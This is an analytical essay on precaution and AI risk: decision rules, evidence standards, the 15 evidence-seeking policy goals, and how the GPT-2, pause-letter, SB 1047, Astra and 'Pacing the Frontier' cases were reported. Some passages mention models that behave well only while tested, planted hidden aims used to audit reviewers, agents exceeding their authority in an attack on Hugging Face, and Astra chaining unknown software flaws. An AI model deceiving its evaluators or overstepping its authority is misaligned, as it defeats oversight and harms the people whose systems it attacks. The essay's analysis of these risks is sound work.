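Under maximin, the best choice is to hold the system back rather than review it. In the invented example, the worst-case loss is 1,000 for release, 20 for holding back and 1,002 for a review, because the developer could pay for the review and then release a dangerous system that the review missed. Holding back remains the best choice however accurate the review is, as long as it could miss something. Someone who relies on the Anti-Catastrophe Principle has an argument for a halt, but needs a different argument for only a review.

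AI probably fails Gardiner's second condition, since people care a great deal about what AI might give them. Sunstein says eliminating AI's worst-case scenarios would also mean losing "extraordinary gains" in money, health and safety. He adds that a society facing many possible catastrophes could spend everything on eliminating one and have nothing left for other dangers, including some 90% likely to happen.

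Sunstein doesn't side with the sceptics either, because he thinks strong protective measures are reasonable when people face a genuine catastrophe of unknown probability and it would be imprudent to "wait and learn". He accepts that society may then take too many precautions. For AI, much therefore depends on whether people can safely wait and learn. Supporters of a review think they can, if they delay release and use the time to test.

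The exact probability matters less when people can agree on a range. Sunstein describes a break-even analysis, in which regulators look for a choice that makes sense across the whole range. If a rule costs $100 million and its benefits lie between $150 million and $5 billion, it is worth adopting wherever in that range the benefits fall.

The same method works in the invented example with a loss of 1,000. If everyone agrees that the chance of danger is between 1% and 5%, a review has the lowest expected loss across that range, so two people at opposite ends of it can agree to a review without settling who is right. The method fails when the range is too wide. Answers in the surveys of AI researchers ranged from 0% to 100%, and no single policy has the lowest expected loss at every probability in that range.

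### Ruin and tiny probabilities

*The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (Taleb, Read and colleagues, 2014) limits the principle to systemic ruin, meaning harm that can spread through a whole system and from which there is no recovery. Nassim Taleb, who writes about risk and rare events, and his co-authors recommend ordinary cost-benefit analysis for local harms. They would allow nuclear power on a small scale, because even a bad accident would stay local, but they want severe limits on genetically modified crops, which can spread uncontrollably and mix with wild plants.

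One argument for precaution is that small risks of ruin add up. If an action carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of ruin and people repeat it 10,000 times, the chance of ruin occurring at least once is 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or about 63%. After 50,000 repetitions it is over 99%. A company that releases one powerful model after another might face a risk of this kind. But this calculation applies only if the risk stays the same each time, and developers could lower it by learning from earlier models, including through reviews.

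Taleb and colleagues argue that doubts about predictions of disaster strengthen the case for acting. If the predictions are unreliable, outcomes much worse than predicted become more likely. Much better outcomes become more likely too, but they can't make up for ruin because nobody recovers from it to enjoy them. This argument works against sceptics whose only complaint is that forecasts about AI are poor, but not against Narayanan and Kapoor, who give reasons to think that the path to catastrophe is blocked.

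Taleb and colleagues also treat the harm from ruin as infinite, since it lasts forever. Any chance of ruin above zero then gives an infinite expected loss, which no finite benefit can outweigh. But releasing an AI system might lead to extinction, and so might holding it back, if that system would have helped to stop an engineered pandemic. Both choices then have an infinite expected loss, so the calculation rules out both and can't show which is worse. It doesn't support a review either, because a test that misses even one dangerous system in a million still leaves an infinite expected loss.

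Treating the loss as finite avoids the infinities but does not answer the objection that a tiny probability of a huge loss can justify almost anything. If the loss in the invented example is a million, a review is worthwhile at a probability of about 1 in 200,000.

One defence is to require evidence that a threat is plausible, not merely possible. The philosopher David Resnik, whose view is discussed in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, wants scientific arguments based, for example, on a known mechanism or a close precedent. The attack on Hugging Face is a precedent for agents that exceed their authority, but there is no such precedent for extinction.

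A second defence is to make potential reviews compete for the same money. A danger with a plausible mechanism and a cheap, informative test should be reviewed before one with neither, even if the second is predicted to kill more people.

These defences make the objection manageable but do not remove it, because someone still has to judge which threats are plausible, and people have judged this badly before. Earlier writers used genetically modified crops and nuclear power to illustrate the case for maximin, and Sunstein observes that these examples now look "badly out of date".

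### How much evidence should come before a rule

The International AI Safety Report describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. AI may advance so fast that they have to decide about a risk before much evidence exists. Acting early may lead to unnecessary or ineffective measures, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society unprepared or mean that governments act too late to prevent the harm. In the invented example, the first mistake causes a loss of 20 and the second a loss of 1,000. A review can ease the dilemma only if it can produce useful evidence before the harm occurs.

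Researchers disagree about how much evidence governments should demand. In a 2024 article, the computer scientist Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors argued that policymakers should require a high standard of evidence for a risk before adopting a "highly committal" policy to address it. All 17 later co-wrote a *Science* article with three others, *Advancing Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2025), which starts from the observation that evidence doesn't automatically inform policy because policymaking is messy. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, goes further than the 2024 article. He wants governments to keep to existing regulation until they understand what risks AI adds to those of other computer systems.

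Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that setting the standard too high can prevent the evidence from ever appearing. They argue that the existing evidence is incomplete partly because companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, fixed the chatbot that had disturbed its users in 2023 but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Some harms to society are also hard to measure in a laboratory.

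A record of safety can mislead as well. The space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine times before it exploded on its tenth launch in 1986. Laplace's rule of succession gives a 1 in 11 chance, or about 9%, that a launch will fail after nine successes in a row.

Casper and colleagues distinguish between two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers can do with their systems, like a ban on a food ingredient. Process regulation limits how developers work, like a rule on nutrition labels. Casper and colleagues accept that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive regulation, but they argue that it is a reason to adopt process regulation, which would require the records and tests that improve understanding. They call such rules evidence-seeking policy and list 15 goals for it.

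| What the goals are for | The 15 goals |
|---|---|
| Building expertise in government | 1. An institute that studies risks and evaluates systems |
| Making developers keep records and report | 2. Registration of frontier systems<br>3. Intended behaviour and basic facts<br>4. Internal risk assessments<br>5. Independent risk assessments<br>6. Plans to reduce risks<br>7. Monitoring after release<br>8. Security measures<br>9. Computing power used<br>10. Shutdown procedures |
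| Making the records matter | 11. Access for the authorities, and for the public to a redacted version<br>12. Courts can compare a developer's records with those of its peers |
| Tracing problems | 13. Labels on AI-generated content<br>14. Protection for whistleblowers<br>15. Incident reports |

By their count, in February 2025 the United States and Britain had each fully met only the first of these goals.

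Most of the list concerns records because companies have a reason not to write dangers down. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning firms that an engineer's email about a possible design fault could help the other side win a lawsuit. If the law requires every developer to keep such records, a careful company is no longer at a disadvantage for being candid. The requirement also lets courts and the public see which developers fell behind the others.

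The two sides agree on more than their slogans suggest. The 2024 article proposed a high standard of evidence only for highly committal policies, along with a registry, evaluations and incident reports. Casper and colleagues complain that it didn't specify what regulators should do about any of these. The two sides therefore disagree mainly over whether the law should compel developers to produce evidence. Casper and colleagues thank Bommasani and another of the article's authors for discussions.

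They report that 5 of the article's 17 authors, including a vice president at Meta and co-founders of several AI companies, had commercial ties that the article did not disclose. They also compare calls for more evidence with the tobacco industry's campaigns to delay regulation. Undisclosed interests are a good reason to look for independent support, but they don't make the article's argument wrong. The tobacco comparison is also imperfect. By 1965 there was already strong evidence that smoking killed people, and the industry's allies disputed it. Sceptics about AI catastrophe can point out that no comparable evidence exists.

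Casper and colleagues say that the requirements would be light, since the large developers have already promised to meet several of them. For registration, they call the harm from some unnecessary paperwork "practically negligible". That is convincing for registration, particularly if a threshold for cost or computing power exempts small firms, but less so for an independent assessment of every frontier system. Casper and colleagues don't estimate what all 15 measures would cost together.

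Some opponents fear that even light rules are the first step to a ban. Casper and colleagues accept that regulation can expand this way, but say officials would tighten the rules only if the evidence persuaded them to, which is the purpose of evidence-based policy. This answer assumes that officials read the evidence well. In the invented example, an official who treated every flagged system as proven dangerous would be wrong about more than nine in ten of them.

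Historical evidence gives opponents only limited support. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Steel examined cases that critics had called excessive precaution and found that often there had been no regulation at all. Where regulation did exist, it was mostly limited and fairly easy to reverse, like a warning label on products containing the sweetener saccharin. An AI agency with a large staff might be harder to reverse than a label. People who propose a review can reduce the fear of a ban by saying in advance which results would let a release go ahead.

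None of the 15 goals requires a developer to hold back a system that fails an assessment, which should also worry people who want AI reviewed. Casper and colleagues rely on courts, public pressure and later laws to act on the information. If the developer in the invented example released every system regardless of the result, the review would prevent nothing, and its cost would raise the expected total at a 1% chance of danger from 10 to 12.

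### What it means to pass

A weak review may be worse than none if people trust it too much. In the invented example, passing the review lowers the chance of danger from 1% to about 0.2%, because 20 dangerous systems remain among the 8,930 that pass. A company that advertised its system as proven safe would be claiming much more than the review had shown.

If a system has a 1% chance of being dangerous and the review has a 1% false alarm rate, the review must also catch at least 41% of dangerous systems to be worth having. Even a review that catches 80% can do harm by making people careless. If users give a system more power because it has passed, and a missed danger then does three times as much damage, the expected loss is 10.14, slightly more than with no review.

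Nobody knows what share of dangerous AI systems today's tests would catch. Casper and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Ren and colleagues that found many tests meant to measure whether a model is harmless mostly measured how capable it was. Taleb and colleagues doubt that controlled experiments can ever reliably show the absence of harm in some complex systems. Tests could also miss a dangerous model that behaves well only while someone is testing it.

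Researchers can measure part of the miss rate by planting a hidden aim in a model and seeing whether examiners who don't know about it can find it. If the examiners miss six of ten planted aims, they catch 40%, which is slightly too few in the invented example. Finding nearly all of them would be encouraging, but an aim that a model acquired by accident could be harder to find than a planted one.

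## How requests for review have been read as predictions of catastrophe

Even a good review may do little if the public hears the request for it as a prediction of disaster. People have read at least five texts published between 2019 and 2026 in roughly this way. Readers sometimes added the prediction themselves, though in other cases they had good reason to infer one. The one-sentence Statement on AI Risk of May 2023 is a useful comparison because it explicitly mentions extinction and proposes no review.

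None of the six texts gives a probability. They differ in the harm they describe and in what would decide the next step.

| Text | Request or action | Worst harm named | What would decide the next step | A stronger or hostile description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI on GPT-2, 2019 | Withhold the full model while people study smaller versions | Fake news, impersonation, abuse and spam on a large scale | Partners' findings, and any misuse of the smaller versions | "Too dangerous to release" |
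| Pause letter, March 2023 | Train nothing more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | Profound risks to humanity | Shared safety rules, audited by outside experts | A "ban" |
| California's SB 1047, vetoed in September 2024 | Safety plans, audits and a means of shutdown for the largest models | Catastrophic harm | Whether the developer had met the requirements | A "shutdown" law |
| OpenAI on Astra, August 2026 | Tighter controls and more tests | Attacks on well-protected computer systems | Whether the model met a written threshold | Halted because it was dangerous |
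| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | US support for tools that could slow AI | Progress beyond human understanding or control | A later decision about whether to use the tools | Researchers "begged" for a slowdown |
| Statement on AI Risk, May 2023 | Treat extinction risk as a global priority | Human extinction | Nothing stated | Public relations |

### GPT-2

GPT-2 was an early language model, a program that continues whatever text a user gives it. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced that the company would publish only a much smaller version and withhold the full model, its training data and its training code. OpenAI feared that people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others and automate the production of abuse, spam and phishing messages. It didn't mention extinction or loss of control. It called the decision an experiment,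 said it was "not sure that it is the right decision today" and promised to discuss the matter again in six months.

In May OpenAI began releasing larger versions in stages, so that people could study the effects of each one before the next came out. It also gave the full model to partners in AI and security research. By August it had released a version half the full size. It planned to release the full model within a few months, but warned that partners' findings or malicious use of the half-size version could change that plan. Of the five cases, this one comes closest to a precautionary review in the strict sense.

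Many people remember GPT-2 as "too dangerous to release", a phrase that doesn't appear in OpenAI's announcement. In April 2026, surprisetalk posted an old Slate story on the technology forum Hacker News under the title *OpenAI says its new model GPT-2 is too dangerous to release (2019)*. Nolan (2025) reports in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* that critics in 2019 thought the company's fears were overblown or disingenuous, and that some suspected a stunt to make an unreleased product look powerful.

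Other people debated whether OpenAI should release GPT-2. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019) made a case for releasing the model but agreed that a proper analysis of misuse needs people from several fields. The Gradient, an online AI magazine, published both an open letter urging release and *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, which argued that developers have to consider misuse before publishing if AI research is to make lasting progress.

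"Too dangerous to release" roughly describes what OpenAI did, since it withheld the model because of the harm people might do with it. But the phrase leaves out OpenAI's doubt and its plan to release the model later, so it describes OpenAI's beliefs poorly. Anyone who remembers OpenAI predicting a catastrophe is adding a claim it did not make.

### The six-month pause

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all laboratories to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wanted laboratories and independent experts to use the time to write shared safety rules, with outside auditors checking compliance. They also said, as quoted in ITPro's *Tech pioneers call for six-month pause of "out-of-control" AI development*, that systems following the rules should be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt" and that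 the request did "not mean a pause on AI development in general".

ITPro's headline leaves out that limit. The signatories had described the race between laboratories as out of control, but the headline applies the phrase to AI development itself, which sounds more like machines escaping from their makers. Fortune (2023) called the request a moratorium in its story and a ban in the story's web address.

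People who took this letter as a call to stop were right. The signatories wanted work to stop before any review, and developers would have had to prove safety beyond a reasonable doubt, the standard used in criminal trials. The pause was to last at least six months, and the letter named no finding that would end it sooner.

Reading the letter as a prediction of catastrophe was partly fair too. The signatories warned of "profound risks to society and humanity" and asked whether people should risk losing control of civilisation, and the institute behind the letter campaigns on existential risk. But people can ask whether to run a risk without predicting the outcome. The signatories were also a mixed group. They included Emad Mostaque, whose company Stability AI was building AI models and who presumably didn't expect those models to cause a catastrophe. A year later, *The Pause Letter* (Aguirre,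 2024), written for the institute, put misinformation first in its list of the risks.

The laboratories didn't pause. By the time the Future of Life Institute published *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023), the organisers had moved on to asking for laws. Critics sometimes point out that the world survived the systems that followed GPT-4. That is slight evidence against any forecast of disaster by then, but it can't show what the proposed audits would have found, because nobody carried them out.

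### California's SB 1047

Senate Bill 1047 covered AI models that cost at least $100 million and needed 10^26 calculations to train, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. Digital Trends' *California governor vetoes expansive AI safety bill* reported that developers would have needed the ability to shut such a model down completely before training it. The bill would also have created a state board to oversee the largest models.

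News outlets described different parts of the bill. The Decoder wrote about published safety protocols and external audits, and The Hill about safety tests before release. Engadget wrote in its headline that the bill aimed to prevent AI disasters. Zvi, who supported the bill, thought most of the required safeguards amounted to having a safety policy, telling the state what it was and then following it. All of these descriptions were accurate, but someone who had read only about the shutdown requirement would probably imagine much more alarmed legislators than someone who had read only about the audits.

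In his veto message, Newsom (2024) agreed with the bill's supporters that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur before taking action", and said that people who saw no problem to solve were wrong. He did not treat the supporters as predicting doom, but objected that a model's size is a poor guide to its danger. A small, specialised model might be as dangerous as a large one, so a law covering only large models could give the public "a false sense of security".

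That is a reasonable objection to the design of the review, and supporters could have answered it by covering dangerous small models too. Newsom also wanted any law to rest on "empirical evidence and science", and he praised federal work on "demonstrable risks". That position is harder to reconcile with the rest of his message because, as Casper and colleagues argue, required tests would supply much of that evidence.

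People who thought fear of catastrophe motivated support for SB 1047 were right about some of its main supporters. One co-sponsor was the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the political arm of the group that published the Statement on AI Risk. The fund's senior policy counsel, Nathan Calvin, said in a California State Senate press release that catastrophic threats "may materialize quickly" and called the veto a "dangerous gamble". Still, a legislator could have voted for audits without believing that a catastrophe was likely, and Newsom took the danger seriously in his veto message even though he opposed the bill.

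### Astra and "cannot rule out"

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, sets levels of capability at which the company has to strengthen its safeguards. A model reaches one of these levels, "Critical", in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such a system when given only a general goal.

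OpenAI reported in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on 7 August 2026, that it "cannot rule out" this level for Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet its new security requirements, set up automatic monitoring of Astra's risky actions, and said it would test the model with government agencies and outside safety groups.

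Early news reports handled the phrase in different ways:

- Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quoted "cannot rule out" in its first sentence.
- Asharq Al-Awsat's *OpenAI Flags Possible Critical Cybersecurity Risk in Upcoming Model, Tightens Controls*, a Reuters report, kept "possible" in the headline.
- Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*, dropped the doubt from the headline but kept it in the summary.
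- TRT Haber's *OpenAI, ChatGPT güncellemesini tehlikeli olduğu gerekçesiyle durdurdu*, from the Turkish state broadcaster, told readers in its headline that OpenAI had halted a ChatGPT update because it was dangerous. The article said only that Astra might have reached the threshold.
- Megaobzor's *Новая модель ИИ от OpenAI оказалась слишком мощной*, from a Russian technology site, quoted the phrase correctly and then reported that OpenAI placed the model at the critical level, which OpenAI had not yet done.

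The word "critical" added to the confusion. OpenAI was using it as the name of a category, but in a headline "critical cyber risk" sounds like a judgement that the situation is dire.

By 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) had described preliminary evidence that Astra "may meet" the threshold. On 1 September, 25 days after the first announcement, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that Astra met it. In one test, experts used Astra to look for flaws in a well-protected web browser. Astra found previously unknown flaws and combined them into an attack that took over the computer when the browser opened a file. In another test, Astra used two previously unknown flaws while working on a set of 20 known ones.

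The stronger reading of the August announcement turned out to be right about Astra's abilities, but it was still wrong about what OpenAI knew on 7 August. OpenAI also hadn't predicted an attack, let alone human extinction. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) records that the company released Astra two days later, after concluding that its safeguards had reduced the risk enough.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

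On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. It warns of "a real risk" that AI capabilities will advance beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, and asks the US government to support international work on technical and political means to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". This isn't strictly a request for a review either, because the signatories wanted governments to prepare the means of slowing AI and decide later whether to use them, much like Sunstein's "option" to prevent an irreversible harm.

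The Next Web's headline, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, described the request accurately. Notebookcheck explained that the requested tools were for use "if necessary". But Hadas Gold's CNN story, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), began by reporting that staff had urged the government to slow AI down so that safety measures could catch up, before quoting the actual request in the next paragraph. Information Age's *'Superhuman' AI agents are actively stealing your data* described the researchers as begging for a slowdown.

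When they were being careful, supporters described the request in more limited terms. Zvi wrote in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the request was to prepare for future coordination and was "not a call to change the pace of development now". Dean Ball of OpenAI, who signed, said he did not know "whether or when" it might be necessary to slow down, but thought it negligent to have no plan for doing so. Another signatory from OpenAI told his accelerationist followers that he was "not in favor of stopping".

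Others who signed went much further. Leo Gao, also of OpenAI, wrote of a "deadly race" and said that people must coordinate a slowdown to survive. Micah Carroll, another OpenAI colleague, thought the world might urgently want an internationally coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Some signatories did expect disaster, but Gao's view should not be attributed to all of them.

Some company leaders' positions were also closer to the headlines than the letter's was. In Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Sam Altman said that he had discussed the "need" to slow development with White House officials. Amodei signed the letter and within seven weeks was publicly asking for slower progress. Readers who took the July letter as a demand for an immediate slowdown misread it, but they were roughly right about the position some of its signatories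 were moving towards.

### The Statement on AI Risk

The Statement on AI Risk, signed in May 2023 by hundreds of AI researchers and other public figures, says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. David Krueger, an AI researcher then at Cambridge, had proposed a one-sentence statement so that people who disagreed about the details could still sign it.

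The statement names the worst possible outcome without making a forecast. Governments plan for nuclear war without predicting one, and a person who put the chance of extinction at 1% could sign as honestly as a person who put it at 90%. But a sceptic can respond only by agreeing or disagreeing about how much extinction matters. OpenAI's study of GPT-2 could have ended with an answer, and its tests of Astra did. Making something a priority has no end point, so a sceptic can't ask which result would satisfy the signatories.

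The Statement probably affected how people interpreted later, more careful requests. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, all signed it, so listeners can reasonably recall its warning about extinction when one of their companies asks for tests. The signatures are evidence of what the chief executives worry about, but a test of hacking skill is still not a test for extinction risk.

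### Why people hear the stronger claim

Headline writers tend to keep the event and drop the condition attached to it. In the reports from CNN, TRT Haber and The Next Web's Constantin, the accurate version was a few lines below the inaccurate one, so the journalists plainly had it. A person who reads only headlines may therefore learn something that the article doesn't support. Lack of space is only a partial excuse, since Reuters kept the condition by adding one word, "possible", and The Next Web did so by adding "a way to" in its headline about the employees' letter. These few reports aren't a systematic sample, so they can't show how often journalists drop the condition.

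People also judge what others believe by what they give up. OpenAI gave up its usual openness for GPT-2 and several weeks of work for Astra, and people naturally infer that it expected trouble. The inference has some basis, because a company that saw no danger would be less likely to make these sacrifices. But a company could justify the same sacrifice by a large chance of modest harm or a small chance of enormous harm, so readers can't tell from the sacrifice how likely the company thinks harm is.

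Supporters make the same inference. Zvi took the employees' letter as proof that many of them are "terrified" of what might happen next. By his count, 1,095 employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had signed on the day the letter came out, or about 4% of the staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The share was 9.8% at Anthropic and 1.9% at Google DeepMind. Senior people signed at a higher rate, and many employees may not have seen the letter by then, so the other 96% weren't all unworried. But signing takes little effort, and Ball's comment doesn't sound terrified.

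A decision to release a model can also affect how people read the warning about it. In the headline of *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*, Fadilpašić (2026) added that the company "releases it anyway". The word "anyway" suggests that OpenAI either hadn't meant its warning or had ignored it. OpenAI's rules allow it to release a model at the Critical level once the safeguards are strong enough, and it had spent August strengthening them. In tests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, compared with 59% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Critics have a better argument than the headline's if they question the quality of the review, because OpenAI chose the tests, ran them and decided what counted as a pass.

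Both sides can also gain from the stronger reading. Opponents find a prophecy easier to ridicule than a request for tests, and a ban easier to oppose than a plan for some later decision. Zvi complains that many opponents of the employees' letter began by ignoring the difference between preparing to slow down and slowing down, though he strongly supports the letter and isn't neutral. The accusation that a warning is a publicity stunt is also most convincing when the warning is read as a prediction of catastrophe, because a warning that a product might help people write spam is unlikely to impress anyone.

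Supporters of review gain urgency when their requests are read as predictions of catastrophe. Nate Soares of MIRI called the employees' letter "softpedalling" and wanted it to ask for the option to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control. When Calvin called Newsom's veto a gamble with public safety, he gave the bill's supporters a better slogan than its audit requirements could have. Members of Congress may not notice the difference between a request for preparation and a demand for a halt, because an office that records voters' letters as for or against AI regulation will count both the same way.

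The people who write these requests are partly to blame for how they are read. Fortune (2026) called the employees' letter "notably careful and slightly vague". Soares pointed to the phrase "emerging risks", which could mean the agents that had just broken into Hugging Face or the replacement of humanity by machines. Zvi replied that the ambiguity was deliberate and that he thought it was the right choice, since it let people with very different fears sign the same letter. The ambiguity also let journalists and opponents choose whichever meaning suited them.

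### When a review finds nothing

In August 2019 OpenAI reported on its study of GPT-2. According to *How to Share Dangerous AI*, OpenAI had found no malicious use of the versions then available, and it released the full model a few months later. This was a good result for a review, because people had checked for a danger and not found it, and OpenAI had gone ahead as planned.

Many people remember OpenAI's decision to delay the full release of GPT-2 as a mistake. In 2025 OpenAI itself said the release had shown "outsized caution" relative to the model's abilities, and attributed this to an old belief that very powerful AI would arrive in a single leap. Miles Brundage, who had helped plan the release and later led the company's policy research, disagreed. He said that nobody had based the decision on that belief, and that many security experts had thanked OpenAI for its care. He granted that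 an immediate release would probably have been fine, but said this did not make it responsible given what people knew in 2019.

Brundage is right about how to judge the decision. Suppose a company examines 20 systems, each with a 5% chance of being seriously dangerous. On average 19 will be safe, and there is a 36% chance that all 20 will be (0.95^20). Anyone who treats each safe system as a failed prediction will count about 19 failures, even if the company's estimate was exactly right and the reviews were well worth doing.

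OpenAI's partners studied GPT-2 and confirmed that people could find its writing as credible as *New York Times* articles and that this writing was very hard to detect. Their findings supported the original worry about what the model could do, although nobody had yet caught anyone misusing it.

The better criticism of OpenAI's caution is that it achieved little. In February, the company admitted that some researchers could copy its work, and hoped only to limit how many did so at first and to allow time for discussion. By August, five other groups had reproduced the full model, so anyone determined to have one didn't have to rely on OpenAI. But this criticism is about whether the precaution worked, and it would apply even if GPT-2 had been dangerous.

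OpenAI followed a similar course with Astra as with GPT-2, but got the opposite answer. It held Astra back because of a risk it couldn't rule out, ran tests, and then released the model in a limited form. If its first announcements were forecasts, OpenAI was wrong about GPT-2 and right about Astra. But as the start of a review, the August announcement would have been just as reasonable if the tests had cleared Astra.

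OpenAI could also describe its findings much more precisely this time. It had defined the Critical level before Astra existed, so outsiders could compare the published evidence with that definition. For GPT-2, the company had said only that a partner's findings or signs of misuse might change its plans. Because it had set no threshold, critics could easily decide afterwards that nobody had ever had reason to worry.

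People may one day count Astra as another false alarm. If its safeguards hold and nobody uses it for a serious attack, it will look from the outside much like a model that was never dangerous. OpenAI's tests showed what Astra could do with the right access, but they can't show how many attacks would have followed an unrestricted release, because no such release took place.

### Crying wolf

Seth Baum (2018), who studies global catastrophic risks, and Andrew Critch and David Krueger (2020) have worried that false alarms about AI could lead people to ignore a real danger later. This is a serious concern for anyone who asks for reviews, since most good reviews will clear the system they examine. If the public reads each request as a prediction of catastrophe, it will count each cleared system as a false alarm, though the people who asked for the review made no such prediction.

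Some anecdotal evidence suggests that people read requests for review as predictions of catastrophe. When Hacker News users discussed Slate's GPT-2 story in April 2026, one listed it with other "classic OpenAI moments" and said that years of hype had become tiresome. In June another thread, AbuAssar's *GPT-2* (2026), turned to Anthropic's warnings about its Mythos model. One user called the newer warning a marketing gimmick and thought caution about GPT-2 had been fairer, because nobody in 2019 knew what fluent machine-written text would lead to. Someone asked what a company could publish that people would accept as genuine, and was told that it was almost impossible.

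A few forum users don't represent the public, and people who post about AI hype may have distrusted the companies anyway. Both threads came before the attack on Hugging Face in July. But they do show that seven years later, some people still use GPT-2 as a reason to dismiss warnings.

However, past false alarms evidently don't stop people from responding to strong new evidence. Three and a half years passed after the pause letter without a catastrophe, yet far more of the industry supported slowing down in September 2026 than in 2023. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* contrasts the many technology leaders who had rejected the earlier call with Altman, Musk, Hassabis and others who now agreed on a slower pace (Musk had also signed in 2023). In 2025 OpenAI called its earlier caution over GPT-2 excessive, but it still delayed parts of its work on Astra the next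 year. People in the industry see the evidence first hand, though, and voters who know only the headlines may react differently.

It's reasonable to trust someone less after a false alarm, as long as the rest of their record counts too. At least three of the seven people credited with OpenAI's original GPT-2 announcement (Amodei, Jack Clark and Ilya Sutskever) signed "Pacing the Frontier", so a critic may reasonably ask how good their judgement has been. Suppose a listener thinks a company is equally likely to be careful or careless with its warnings. A careful company warns about 10% of its safe systems, and a careless one about 90%. After one warning about a system that proves safe, the listener should put the chance that the company is careful at 10%. If the company also released two safe systems without issuing a warning about either, the chance rises to 90%, because a careless company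 would rarely have kept quiet twice.

Hardly anyone hears about the warnings a company didn't give. OpenAI had placed Astra's predecessors below the Critical level in cybersecurity, and those decisions got much less attention than the announcement about Astra. But not all of them reflect well on the company. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had placed one level below Critical, took part in the attack on Hugging Face, so a full record would have to include dangers that OpenAI underestimated as well as those it overestimated.

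## Whether people divide over the evidence or over who is speaking

A speaker's record can help people judge how far to trust a warning, but Jacob Coxon had very little public record. The Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* describes him as a 27-year-old mathematician with almost no online presence, who wasn't a major figure even among AI safety advocates. He resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and posted his reasons on X. Within a week, rival chief executives, the US president and the Chinese foreign ministry had joined the argument over his resignation.

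| Date (2026) | Event | Did the reply address the claim or the speaker? |
|---|---|---|
| 8 September | Coxon resigns and says that people who build AI fear it could kill everyone | |
| 8 September | Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, says Coxon is right | The claim |
| 9–10 September | Critics look into Coxon's funding, friends and time at Anthropic | The speaker |
| 12–13 September | Dario Amodei calls for slower progress, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk agree | The claim |
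| 14 September | China's foreign ministry objects to "fear-mongering" | Mostly the speakers |
| 14 September | President Trump calls the fears a hoax and a conspiracy | Both, but mostly the speakers |
| 14 September | Jensen Huang of Nvidia agrees with Trump that there is too much alarm | The claim |

### What Coxon said

Indulge Express' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*, MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) and Attack of the Fanboy's *Why Did Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Resign?* quote different parts of his posts. Together they contain four claims:

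- People who build AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the decade". Executives and senior researchers soften their words for the press but admit their fear in private.
- OpenAI and Anthropic are both racing towards self-improving superintelligence, and neither is behaving responsibly.
- AI systems will soon be able to "hack anything", transform any field overnight and acquire real power.
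- Preventing a global race may require costly measures, such as a temporary ban on making models more capable.

Coxon gave no probability, and "could" commits him to very little. His deadline also shifted as others repeated it. Hindustan Times' *'We really believe AI could kill all humans'* reported that he expected the danger "within the next decade", which moves it from about 2030 to 2036. Still, people who heard a forecast had some basis for it. When an interviewer asked about the label "doomer", Coxon accepted it if it means someone who thinks "we're going to die if we don't change what we're doing", which is a conditional forecast. A temporary ban is also a much stronger request than a precautionary review.

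Coxon's honesty matters much more in judging the first claim, which is testimony about private conversations, than in judging the third, which anyone can check against what AI systems do.

Hubinger backed the first claim within hours. TMTPost's *Anthropic研究员称AI未来十年“灭绝人类”概率超10%* dates his reply to 8 September local time, though Stanciuc dates it to the following day. He wrote that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI causing human extinction within ten years at more than 10%. Readers could then rely on Hubinger's own statement, rather than Coxon's word, that a senior researcher at Anthropic feared human extinction.

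However, Hubinger's figure doesn't quite match Coxon's deadline. At a constant yearly risk, 10% over ten years comes to a little over 4% by the end of 2030. It would be lower if most of the danger comes later, which it might, because Hubinger is worried about a superintelligence that nobody has built yet. It is also unclear from his "we" how many colleagues agree with him.

### The inquiry into his friends and funders

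On 9 September, Parker Thayer of the Capital Research Center wrote that Coxon's resignation looked like the start of a "VERY sophisticated and well-funded PR operation" to help Democrats regulate AI. As evidence, Townhall (2026), a conservative news site, reported that Coxon received a $20,000 scholarship in 2022 from Good Ventures, a foundation of Dustin Moskovitz, who funds AI safety advocacy and has invested in Anthropic. It also reported that three prominent advocates reposted Coxon's announcement within 15 minutes. Townhall conceded that this does not necessarily disprove what Coxon said.

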